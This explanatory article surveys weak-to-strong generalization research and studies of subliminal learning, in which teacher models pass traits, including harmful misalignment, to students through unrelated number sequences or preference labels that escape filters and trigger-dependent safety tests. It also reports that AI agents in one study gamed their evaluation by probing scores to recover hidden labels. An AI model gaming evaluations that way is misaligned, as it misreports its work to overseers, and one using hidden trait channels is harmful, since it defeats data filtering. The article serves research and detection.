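Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which will work less well if models start giving answers that people can't judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this problem in advance by using a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of a superhuman model. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger student outperforms the weaker teacher that labelled its training data.

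The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling for what the student could achieve. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the teacher's level to that ceiling:

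PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 74, the student has recovered 14 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 70%. The PGR is zero if the student only matches the teacher and negative if it does worse.

A student can have a higher PGR than another and still be less accurate. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, taught two newer vision models. One reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. The second student was more accurate, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was much further above AlexNet's accuracy.

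The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and over 40% for some pairs close in size |
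| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the results were worst for predicting people's preferences. This task was the closest to the problem that motivated the research, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

On the language questions, Burns and colleagues improved the results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. In the simplest version, the training target is the average of the teacher's probability and the student's best guess. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3. Ordinary training would push the student towards 0.6. But the student's best guess is "no", which counts as 0 for "yes", so the averaged target is 0.3 and the student's probability doesn't change. With the smallest teacher and the largest student,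 the method raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Burns and colleagues also tested training data that had gaps but no errors. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on the test overall, including on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. But on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

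### Later attempts to recover more of the gap

The basic effect also appears in open models. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* reports that a student with 8 billion weights beat its teacher, which had half a billion, on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. Most attempts to enlarge the effect failed. Rewarding confidence helped on 16 of the datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. Discarding the labels that conflicted most with the student's internal representations made the results worse.

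The largest reported gain is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which the newsletter Import AI covered in April 2026. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the best method reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

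One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines its label with the student's own initial opinion. For example, suppose the teacher says "yes" on a kind of example where it is right 70% of the time, but the student initially gives "yes" a probability of only 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "yes" is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

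so the corrected label is closer to "no". If the student had started with no opinion, at 50%, the result would have been 0.70 and the teacher's label would have stood.

When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained only half a point, less than the random variation between runs. They attribute this to the student's initial judgments, which were too weak on that data to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. On smaller models, the agents' best method also worked for judging mathematics and programming answers, while another of their methods worked for mathematics but not programming.

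A weak teacher also could not achieve the 97% alone. The agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked, and they received a score for each based on the correct labels. Those labels therefore guided the search, although no student was supposed to train on them. Some agents exploited the scores to work out the correct labels, by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed.

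Biased data can make weak-to-strong training fail altogether. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels, where most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The minority of images have the unusual background. Let l be the minority's share of the teacher's training images, u its share of the images that the teacher labels for the student, and t its share of the test images. In one instance of their theory, where the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the errors are proportional to

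Teacher: 2 + 20 × (t − l)²

Student: 1 + 20 × (u − l)²

With l = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1.0 if its images have the same mix of backgrounds as the teacher's. If only a tenth of its images have unusual backgrounds, the student's error is 2.8, and no amount of extra data would bring it down to the teacher's. The student learns the average of the teacher's mistakes over its own images, and that average is smallest when those images have the same mix as the teacher's training images.

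Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four image datasets. When the teacher had trained on biased data, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced the student's advantage over the teacher. A developer who tries to correct for a biased teacher by balancing the images it labels could therefore make the student worse. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

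### The misfit theorem

It may seem odd that a student can improve on its teacher when its training only rewards agreement. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, the student improves by at least as much as it fails to agree. They measure everything by average squared difference. The teacher's error is its average squared difference from the correct answers, and the misfit is the student's average squared difference from the teacher after training. The theorem is

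student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

Suppose two identical flats are each worth £300,000, and a teacher values them at £340,000 and £280,000. The student cannot distinguish the flats, so it must give both the same price, and the closest fit to the teacher's valuations is £310,000. In thousands of pounds, the teacher's errors are 40 and −20, so its average squared error is 1,000. The student differs from the teacher by 30 on each flat, a squared difference of 900, and from the true price by 10, a squared error of 100. The student has removed the part of the teacher's error that differed between the flats and kept the shared part, an average overvaluation of £10,000.

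In the proof, each complete set of answers is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The teacher's answers are W and the correct answers are T. The student can reach only some of the points, and training brings it to S, the reachable point nearest to W. The proof assumes that T is also reachable and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.

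The student could therefore move from S along the straight line to T without leaving the set. If the angle at S between the directions to W and T were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards T would also bring the student closer to W. But S is the nearest reachable point to W, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite it is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. That side runs from W to T, so the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error, which is the theorem.

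### Whether the assumptions hold

Because the misfit can't be negative, the theorem implies the student never does worse than its teacher. This depends on convexity. Suppose the student in the example could tell the flats apart but could choose only the correct pair of prices or the pair £340,000 and £270,000. It would choose the second pair, which is closer to the teacher's valuations, and its error would be 1,250, higher than the teacher's 1,000. The set is convex if the student trains only its final layer, which computes weighted sums of fixed features. Fine-tuning a whole network generally doesn't give a convex set, although Charikar and colleagues' experiments suggest the pattern often still holds.

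The student must also be able to produce the correct answers. If its lowest possible average squared error is ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε. Even a small ε matters. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, more than the improvement of 0.08 in the example above.

In an experiment on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, Charikar and colleagues estimated each student's error by subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error. For the best of eight teachers, this gave 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07. The other seven students also had larger errors than the formula allows. The formula was still useful for comparing teachers, because the teacher with the lowest predicted student error produced the best student.

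The role of reachability is clearest when the better model teaches the worse one. When Charikar and colleagues tried this, the misfit between student and teacher matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. A large misfit therefore shows that the student has changed the teacher's answers, but not whether it has improved them. With little pretraining data, even a smaller network could be the better model, because it had learned better features.

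The theorem also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the teacher across all inputs. In practice, the student trains on a limited sample. This adds an error inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples.

The last assumption is the squared loss, which most classifiers and language models don't use. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, but the student has to minimise the KL divergence with teacher and student swapped, as in on-policy distillation. The paper also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging the outputs of many students that share the same features. The extra error this causes shrinks to zero as the number of students grows.

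In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) drop the assumptions of both convexity and reachability, which adds an error term for which they give a formula. The term is zero when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, and for one type of linear model it approaches zero as the student gets larger. Under squared loss, a student that matches this average keeps the errors all the teachers share but not those that vary between teachers, which account for the misfit. This suggests training on several teachers' labels, which earlier experiments had found helpful. The theory also gives a reason to prefer confident students, which fits Burns and colleagues' results on language questions.

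More disagreement with the teacher may help the student, but training reduces that disagreement. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's gain is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining disagreement, so a student that fits its teacher perfectly gains nothing. They prove a similar limit for calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), so a student that closely fits an overconfident teacher will also be overconfident.

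### Where the improvement comes from

The misfit theorem relates the size of the improvement to the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why the student would be able to learn the correct answers but not the teacher's mistakes. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives three possible reasons.

One explanation for a student outperforming its teacher is that the teacher fitted the noise in its own training data too closely because its penalty on large weights was too small. In Moniri and Hassani's linear model, the best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of training examples. With 100 features, 200 examples and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.5. If the teacher used 0.1, a student with a suitable penalty of its own can do better, as long as the student has more examples than features.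 If the teacher used 0.5 or more, no student of this kind can beat it. The explanation therefore applies only to teachers whose own training could have been better.

A student can beat even a teacher with the best λ if the student's penalty suits the task better. For example, the student might penalise irrelevant features heavily and useful ones lightly, while the teacher penalises them all equally. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a better design or better pretraining could give a student this advantage.

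Their third explanation depends on what the student learned in pretraining. They consider a task with an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. A teacher that can do only the easy part can teach it to a student that can already do the hard part, and the student can then do the whole task. By this account, weak-to-strong generalization mostly elicits abilities the student already has. This probably comes closest to what happened in the OpenAI experiments. The largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks when shown five correct examples as they did after fine-tuning, so they must already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

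*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a related explanation for how a student that starts at 60% could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%. The two models may answer different questions correctly. If both are right on 45 of 100 questions, at least one is right on 85, so a student that combined their knowledge could reach 75. If the teacher can already answer every question the student can, at least one is right on only 70.

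Liu and colleagues' theory also predicts larger gains when the teacher and student represent the inputs more differently. This is compatible with the grid study's finding that better-aligned teachers are more effective, because the grid study's teachers revealed one example per category, while the teachers in Liu and colleagues' theory label many examples that they didn't choose.

### Copying mistakes and correcting them

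The same student can both correct and copy its teacher's mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, large students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned the teacher's errors, sometimes before they had seen all the examples once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher on new examples recovered only about 5 of those points.

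To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers for a set of science questions. The first kind used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and the student ended up barely better than the teacher. The second kind was equally accurate, but its errors came from randomly flipping correct labels, and the student became much more accurate than those labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some labels from a teacher of the first kind, the student recovered to about that teacher's original accuracy, which means it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

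A student will start copying its teacher's errors if they follow a simple pattern. When all the errors were on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster than it learned a real teacher's errors. In the most extreme version, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This cut the PGR from about 20% to 0.2% without the reward for confidence, and from about 80% to under 5% with it.

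Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to reproduce. They warn that their results could therefore be too optimistic for students with human teachers, because future models trained on human text may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

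Teacher and student may also make similar mistakes before any teaching takes place. *CritICL* (2026) ranked kinds of failure by how often they occurred in small and large models from the same family. The small models' combined ranking had a correlation with the large model's of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. This suggests that a student may be least able to correct the kinds of mistakes that a teacher from its own family makes most often, though it doesn't show that the models fail on the same questions.

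Training on a weak teacher's labels can also improve a student's representation of the task, even while its answers still contain the teacher's mistakes. On some of the language questions, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to predict answers from a large model's internal features. The classifier was 72% accurate with the original model and 78% accurate after the model had been fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels. A model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels was 82% accurate. A few correct labels might therefore be enough to remove some of the remaining errors, but this experiment used many.

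### When each student becomes the next teacher

A student that improves on its teacher could label data for the next student, which might improve further. In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models in three steps, with each model teaching a larger one. The largest model did better than when the smallest taught it directly. This method brought only small gains on language questions and none on predicting preferences. It makes most sense for chess, where students learned well from teachers close to their own size and poorly from much smaller ones.

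Without a larger model at each step, there is less reason to expect an improvement. EleutherAI had a student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels, and repeated the process. Performance didn't consistently improve. The misfit theorem explains why. The fresh copy can reproduce the first student's answers exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. EleutherAI expects that many rounds would bring the student to whatever function is most natural for it, whether or not that function is related to the task.

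In a long chain, small errors can also build up until the models' outputs no longer resemble the original data, which researchers call model collapse. Rare cases are especially likely to disappear. If an answer makes up 1% of the data and a model has the same 1% chance of giving it in each new example, there is a 37% chance that a set of 100 examples won't include it. A student that learns only from a set without the answer can't pass it on.

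Errors can add up when each model learns from the one before it. Suppose the original data are 100 measurements that vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each model learns the average of its data and generates 100 new measurements around it for the next model. The first model's average is typically off by 0.1. Each later model keeps the previous model's error and adds a new one of about the same size in a random direction. After 100 models, the typical error is 1, as large as the spread of the original measurements.

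The usual reply is that nobody has to throw the original data away. If each model instead trains on the originals and everything generated since, the new data make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. The hundredth model's sampling error has only a hundredth of the effect it would have had by itself. Errors in random directions combine through their squares, so the typical error after k models is

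0.1 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This never exceeds 0.13, however long the chain. Any rare answers in the original data also remain available to every model.

Keeping the original data prevents this kind of drift, but it can't correct mistakes already in them. If every husky in snow is labeled a wolf in the original data, every model in the chain will learn the same mistake. This approach also requires good original data, but weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where correct labels are scarce.

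Developers now routinely train on other models' outputs, and their models have kept improving, so model-written data doesn't lead to collapse by itself. But the students have already learned from large amounts of human text, and developers often discard answers that fail a check. Any such check adds information that the teacher didn't supply. For example, Wen and colleagues' agents trained many copies of a student, picked the one that scored best against the correct labels, and had it teach the next generation. The researchers class this as cheating because the choice depended on labels that were supposed to be hidden.

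The weak-to-strong experiments are too short to show whether a long chain would collapse. The chess chains had three steps, and EleutherAI stopped after two rounds of relabelling.

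## Traits that pass through examples that do not mention them

A teacher model can pass on a trait through examples that contain no mistakes and have nothing to do with the trait. This hidden trait transfer is called subliminal learning in the literature. Someone who knows the right answers can spot a teacher's wrong labels, but checking for wrong labels would not reveal this kind of transfer.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that one model can pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers. In a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation), they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This teacher then continued 30,000 sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted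 list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. The student was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the system prompt. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

The same thing happened with all ten animals and trees in the main experiment. Numbers from a teacher with no system prompt, or with a different favourite, did not have this effect, so training on numbers in general was not the cause.

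Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gives hostile answers in unrelated conversations. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher like this from GPT-4.1 and trained a student on its number sequences, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then asked the student innocuous questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Nearly 10% of its answers were harmful. The figure was under 1% when the teacher had learned from secure code, or from the same insecure code paired with requests that said it was for educational purposes.

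In the most realistic version, the harmful teacher wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed the 56% of solutions that had wrong answers or that another model judged even slightly suspect. The student still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, and some recommended murder. Meaningful traces of the trait are harder to rule out in these solutions than in lists of numbers, because ordinary language offers many more ways to hint at something.

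Missed hints about the trait are unlikely to explain its transfer through number sequences. The sequences used only 16 different characters, and a model asked to identify the hidden trait from the data did no better than chance. When the student read the examples in its prompt instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change, even with the whole dataset in the prompt. Developers often filter a teacher's outputs before training on them, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) warned in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may be unable to prevent this kind of transfer, even in principle.

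### What shared starting weights contribute

The numbers usually passed on a trait only when the student was built from the same model as the teacher. When Cloud and colleagues tested pairings of four OpenAI models, the only two different models that passed a trait to each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

The paper proves a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step on any task, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step never points away from the teacher's and, except in special cases, makes the student better at the teacher's task.

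A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its tendency to name owls is a + b, and its tendency to write the digit 7 is 3a + b. Training the teacher on owls raises both weights by 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write 7 by 0.4. Training the student to match only the teacher's digits changes each of the student's weights in proportion to that weight's effect on the tendency to write 7. With a step size of 0.1, a rises by 0.12 and b by 0.04, so the student's tendency to name owls rises by 0.16. More generally, if the tendency to write 7 were pa + qb, the student's tendency to name owls would rise by 0.01 × (p + q)², which can't be negative.

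In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on the others, so if a student started with different weights, its tendency to write 7 might be a − 3b. Training the student towards a target 0.4 higher would change a by 0.04 and b by −0.12, which would lower its tendency to name owls by 0.08.

The theorem covers one tiny training step on the teacher's full probabilities, but the experiments use many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher was only given a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues did find transfer from teachers they had fine-tuned to prefer an animal, a setup closer to the one the theorem describes.

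They also tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. This was a more extreme version of the experiment in which Hinton and colleagues withheld every 3 from the student. They gave the network 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher only on its ten ordinary outputs, one per digit. They then trained the student, a copy of the untrained network, to match only the teacher's 50 extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then recognise digits with high accuracy, although it had never seen a digit or a label for one.

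A student with different starting weights didn't learn the digits. But it did learn something if the researchers first trained it to imitate the extra outputs that the teacher had produced before learning about digits. It learned about as much even when its design differed from the teacher's. The transfer therefore depends on the two networks responding alike at the start, which ordinary distillation can bring about.

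Two separately trained models may share concepts without sharing the accidental associations that let a trait pass through unrelated examples. Both may treat owls as similar to eagles, which would help one choose examples of birds for the other. But there is no reason to expect that a preference for owls would make both slightly more likely to write a 7. Two copies of one model share all such associations, so one can pass its preference to the other through numbers.

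Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found evidence that the links between a trait and the examples that transmit it are accidental. If the links depended on meaning, for example if a teacher that prefers cats wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, then adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken the transfer. They added noise to a model and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in the student's preferences was 1.9 times as large as without noise for a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large for a Llama model. They tried only one way of adding noise, so the result shows that accidental structure can carry a trait, but not that it accounts for all the transfer in an unaltered model.

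### Linked tokens and diverging tokens

Zur and colleagues gave the first detailed explanation in 2025. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't adjust all the scores independently. Making "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens, such as "087", more likely. If the link works in both directions, a student that learns to write "087" more often will also say "owl" more often.

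Schrodi and colleagues then removed the linked tokens from the training data, and the trait still passed to the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also object that a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving model never names the cat when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, the student should name it here too.

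Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to what they call divergence tokens. Suppose one teacher prefers owls and another prefers cats, and both are continuing the same sequence. They would usually write the same next digit, but occasionally the owl teacher would write a 4 where the cat teacher would write a 6. These few positions provide most of the signal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving these positions out of the training loss eliminates the effect.

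Very small differences between teachers can add up over a large dataset. Suppose a model writes a 7 in 10% of positions normally and in 11% with the owl prompt. The KL divergence between the two is 0.00054 nats per digit. A dataset of 10,000 examples, each with ten three-digit numbers, contains 300,000 digits, so the total divergence is 162 nats. If the dataset was generated with the owl prompt, it would typically be about 10^70 times as probable with the prompt as without it, although no single sequence would look unusual.

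In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) observed this accumulation during training. They scored each sequence by how much more probable the biased prompt made it, and measured how far training moved the student towards the trait. The correlation between the two was 0.05 to 0.27 for single sequences, but 0.77 to 0.85 when they sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average score therefore predicts its effect on the student much better than a single sequence's score does.

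This explains where the signal is and how it grows, but not why a student that copies a few digits ends up preferring a particular animal.

### A single direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more cheerful. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

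Blank and colleagues found the teacher's steering vector by averaging its activations on many prompts with the trait's system prompt, then subtracting the average with a neutral system prompt. Suppose there were only three activations, with averages of (1, 3, 0.5) for the owl prompt and (1, 1, 1.5) for the neutral one. The steering vector would be (0, 2, −1). The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes to its activations. If that were (0.1, 1, −0.4), the student would have moved in almost the same direction as the teacher, but about half as far. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, would be 0.99. In the experiments, the similarity between the student's vector and the teacher's rose steadily during training, but it stayed around 0.1 for students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

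Blank and colleagues also tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary for the trait, since two vectors can point the same way without causing anything. When they removed the teacher's system prompt and added its vector instead, the resulting numbers still passed on the trait, so the vector was sufficient. When they kept the system prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the trait without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait. The rest must come from other changes, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything.

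This account explains how meaningless data can carry a trait. Adding a vector for owls makes a model talk about owls and also changes unrelated outputs such as digits. The filter removes mentions of owls but leaves the changed digits. The student can reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. The same concept would change the digits differently in another model. Blank and colleagues added a model's own trait vectors to help it predict numbers. The vectors helped much less reliably with another model's numbers than with the model's own, and in one direction they made the predictions worse.

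It also suggests why some traits don't transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original Qwen model named the animal when steered towards it, and how often a student named it after training on the numbers. The correlation between the two rates was 0.75. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of them transferred. Part of this correlation could arise because the model is unlikely to name certain animals under any circumstances, so the tests that added and removed vectors are better evidence. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which have no meaning. The students learned those vectors too, but acquired no recognisable trait.

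Hadley and Gultepe reach a different conclusion about teachers that get their trait from a system prompt. When they steered the teacher with a vector, the student's changes closely matched that vector at the layer where they had added it. When they used a system prompt, the match was weak, although the student acquired the preference at least as strongly. They also froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the numbers. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning when the data came from steered teachers, but failed when it came from prompted ones.

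Blank and colleagues derived their vector from the system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to talk about the animal, which may affect the activations differently from an instruction to love it. This difference in method could explain the weak match, but not why training a vector directly failed. The two groups also used different models. For prompted teachers, a single direction is therefore a good approximation in some models and perhaps not in others.

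### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments use low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, which is cheaper than adjusting all of a model's weights. It freezes each large table of weights W and learns a correction made from two narrow tables:

new weights = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. The correction can change W in only a few independent ways, and a higher rank allows more.

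Nief and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B the effect rises with the rank and then falls. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student with the right amount of freedom matches the digits by adopting the teacher's preference, while other students match them without adopting it.

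The system prompt matters just as much. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named the wolf, depending on the system prompts Nief and colleagues used in training and testing. The original model named it 8.9% of the time. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts just describe the model as a helpful assistant with that name.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
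|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student trained with the Qwen prompt shows a strong preference for wolves when tested with that prompt, but is close to the original model without it. Nief and colleagues traced this to the word "Qwen", which had become a trigger. Applying the learned correction only while the model processed that word restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere else did not. A safety test that used a different prompt from the one in training could therefore miss a trait.

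They conclude that hidden trait transfer is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning. That claim is too general, because Cloud and colleagues' digit network learned without low-rank fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues also got their most consistent language-model results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, provide further evidence against it. They suspected that the standard method makes it hard for a student to learn anything equivalent to a new system prompt. Adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt in both training and testing made the effect much stronger. The effect also grew when they trained only the table that turns each token into a vector, without a low-rank correction. Both changes produced transfer in Llama models that had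 shown almost none.

The training algorithm also matters. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent, even though both fitted the numbers about equally well. They attribute this to a few weights with very large gradients, which drown out the small, consistent push towards the trait. Another group got the trait to transfer with plain gradient descent after adjusting its settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

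Results differ even for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe's student models, trained on three times as many examples, named the target animal almost every time. Liu and colleagues' student models named owls 18% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs. So failing to find the effect in one setup is only weak evidence that a model cannot pick up a trait this way.

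### Transfer between different models

Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to favor transfer between models. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 whose probability under that student model increased most when the owl prompt was added. The table shows how often the students named the owl after training.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
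|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The original Qwen and Llama models named the owl about 1% of the time, so these students learned little or nothing from another model's numbers. Yet in five of the six mixed pairs, the chosen sequences had a higher average score at the start than those in the student's own same-model pair. An initial match between the data and the trait is evidently not enough if later training steps don't keep moving the student toward the trait.

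Numbers may be unusually poor at passing traits between different models. According to Hu and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that traits can pass between different models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects. The traits included a changed attitude towards political figures.

Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that the teacher doesn't even have to write anything. Their method starts with an existing preference dataset, in which each question has one answer marked as better and one as worse. It selects the pairs for which a system prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the better answer:

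score = ln [P(better | prompt) / P(worse | prompt)] − ln [P(better) / P(worse)]

If the teacher normally gives the better answer twice the probability of the worse one, and three times the probability when prompted to be evil, the pair's score is ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41. The highest-scoring pairs appear unrelated to evil.

Hu and colleagues used this method to have a model with a billion weights select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once for flattery and once for harmfulness. They then trained that model and four unrelated models on each selection. Training on these selections produced more of the intended trait than training on randomly selected pairs. Since the models didn't share starting weights, the selected pairs must differ from the rest in some way that different models respond to alike. This is closer to agreement on concepts than to the accidental link between owls and digits, even if people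 can't see the pattern.

A biased judge can have a similar effect even when the student writes all the examples. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, with a system prompt about loving cats, picked the sequences that this system prompt favoured most and least. Training the student to prefer the most favoured sequences raised its preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. The results were less consistent for other animals, and weakest for pandas.

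Magistrali and colleagues describe this as sending one bit per example, because each label only marks which of two sequences is better. But the judge also chose those two from five sequences. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst, so each choice can carry up to 4.3 bits. That is still far less than a whole sequence written by the teacher can carry.

### Detecting a hidden trait

Neither inspecting the examples nor looking at how a model's activations respond to them reveals the trait. Hadley and Gultepe had some success with gradients, the directions in which the examples would push the model during training. When the data came from steered teachers, the gradients were detectably similar to the teacher's vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. They revealed nothing when the data came from prompted teachers. Even where the method worked, it required a list of possible traits to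 compare against.

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that doesn't need such a list. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the system prompt that best predicts a prompted teacher's data is the one that produced it, so the hidden trait can be found by searching for that prompt. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE first trains 128 vectors, used in place of a system prompt, to make the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to put its system prompt into words. The model writes several candidate sentences at a time, and SALVE keeps those that predict the data best and builds on them.

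SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on numbers from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Models given these prompts named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts. An earlier method that also asks the model to describe trained vectors found the right animal 17 times. Seven methods that search for the text in other ways never found it.

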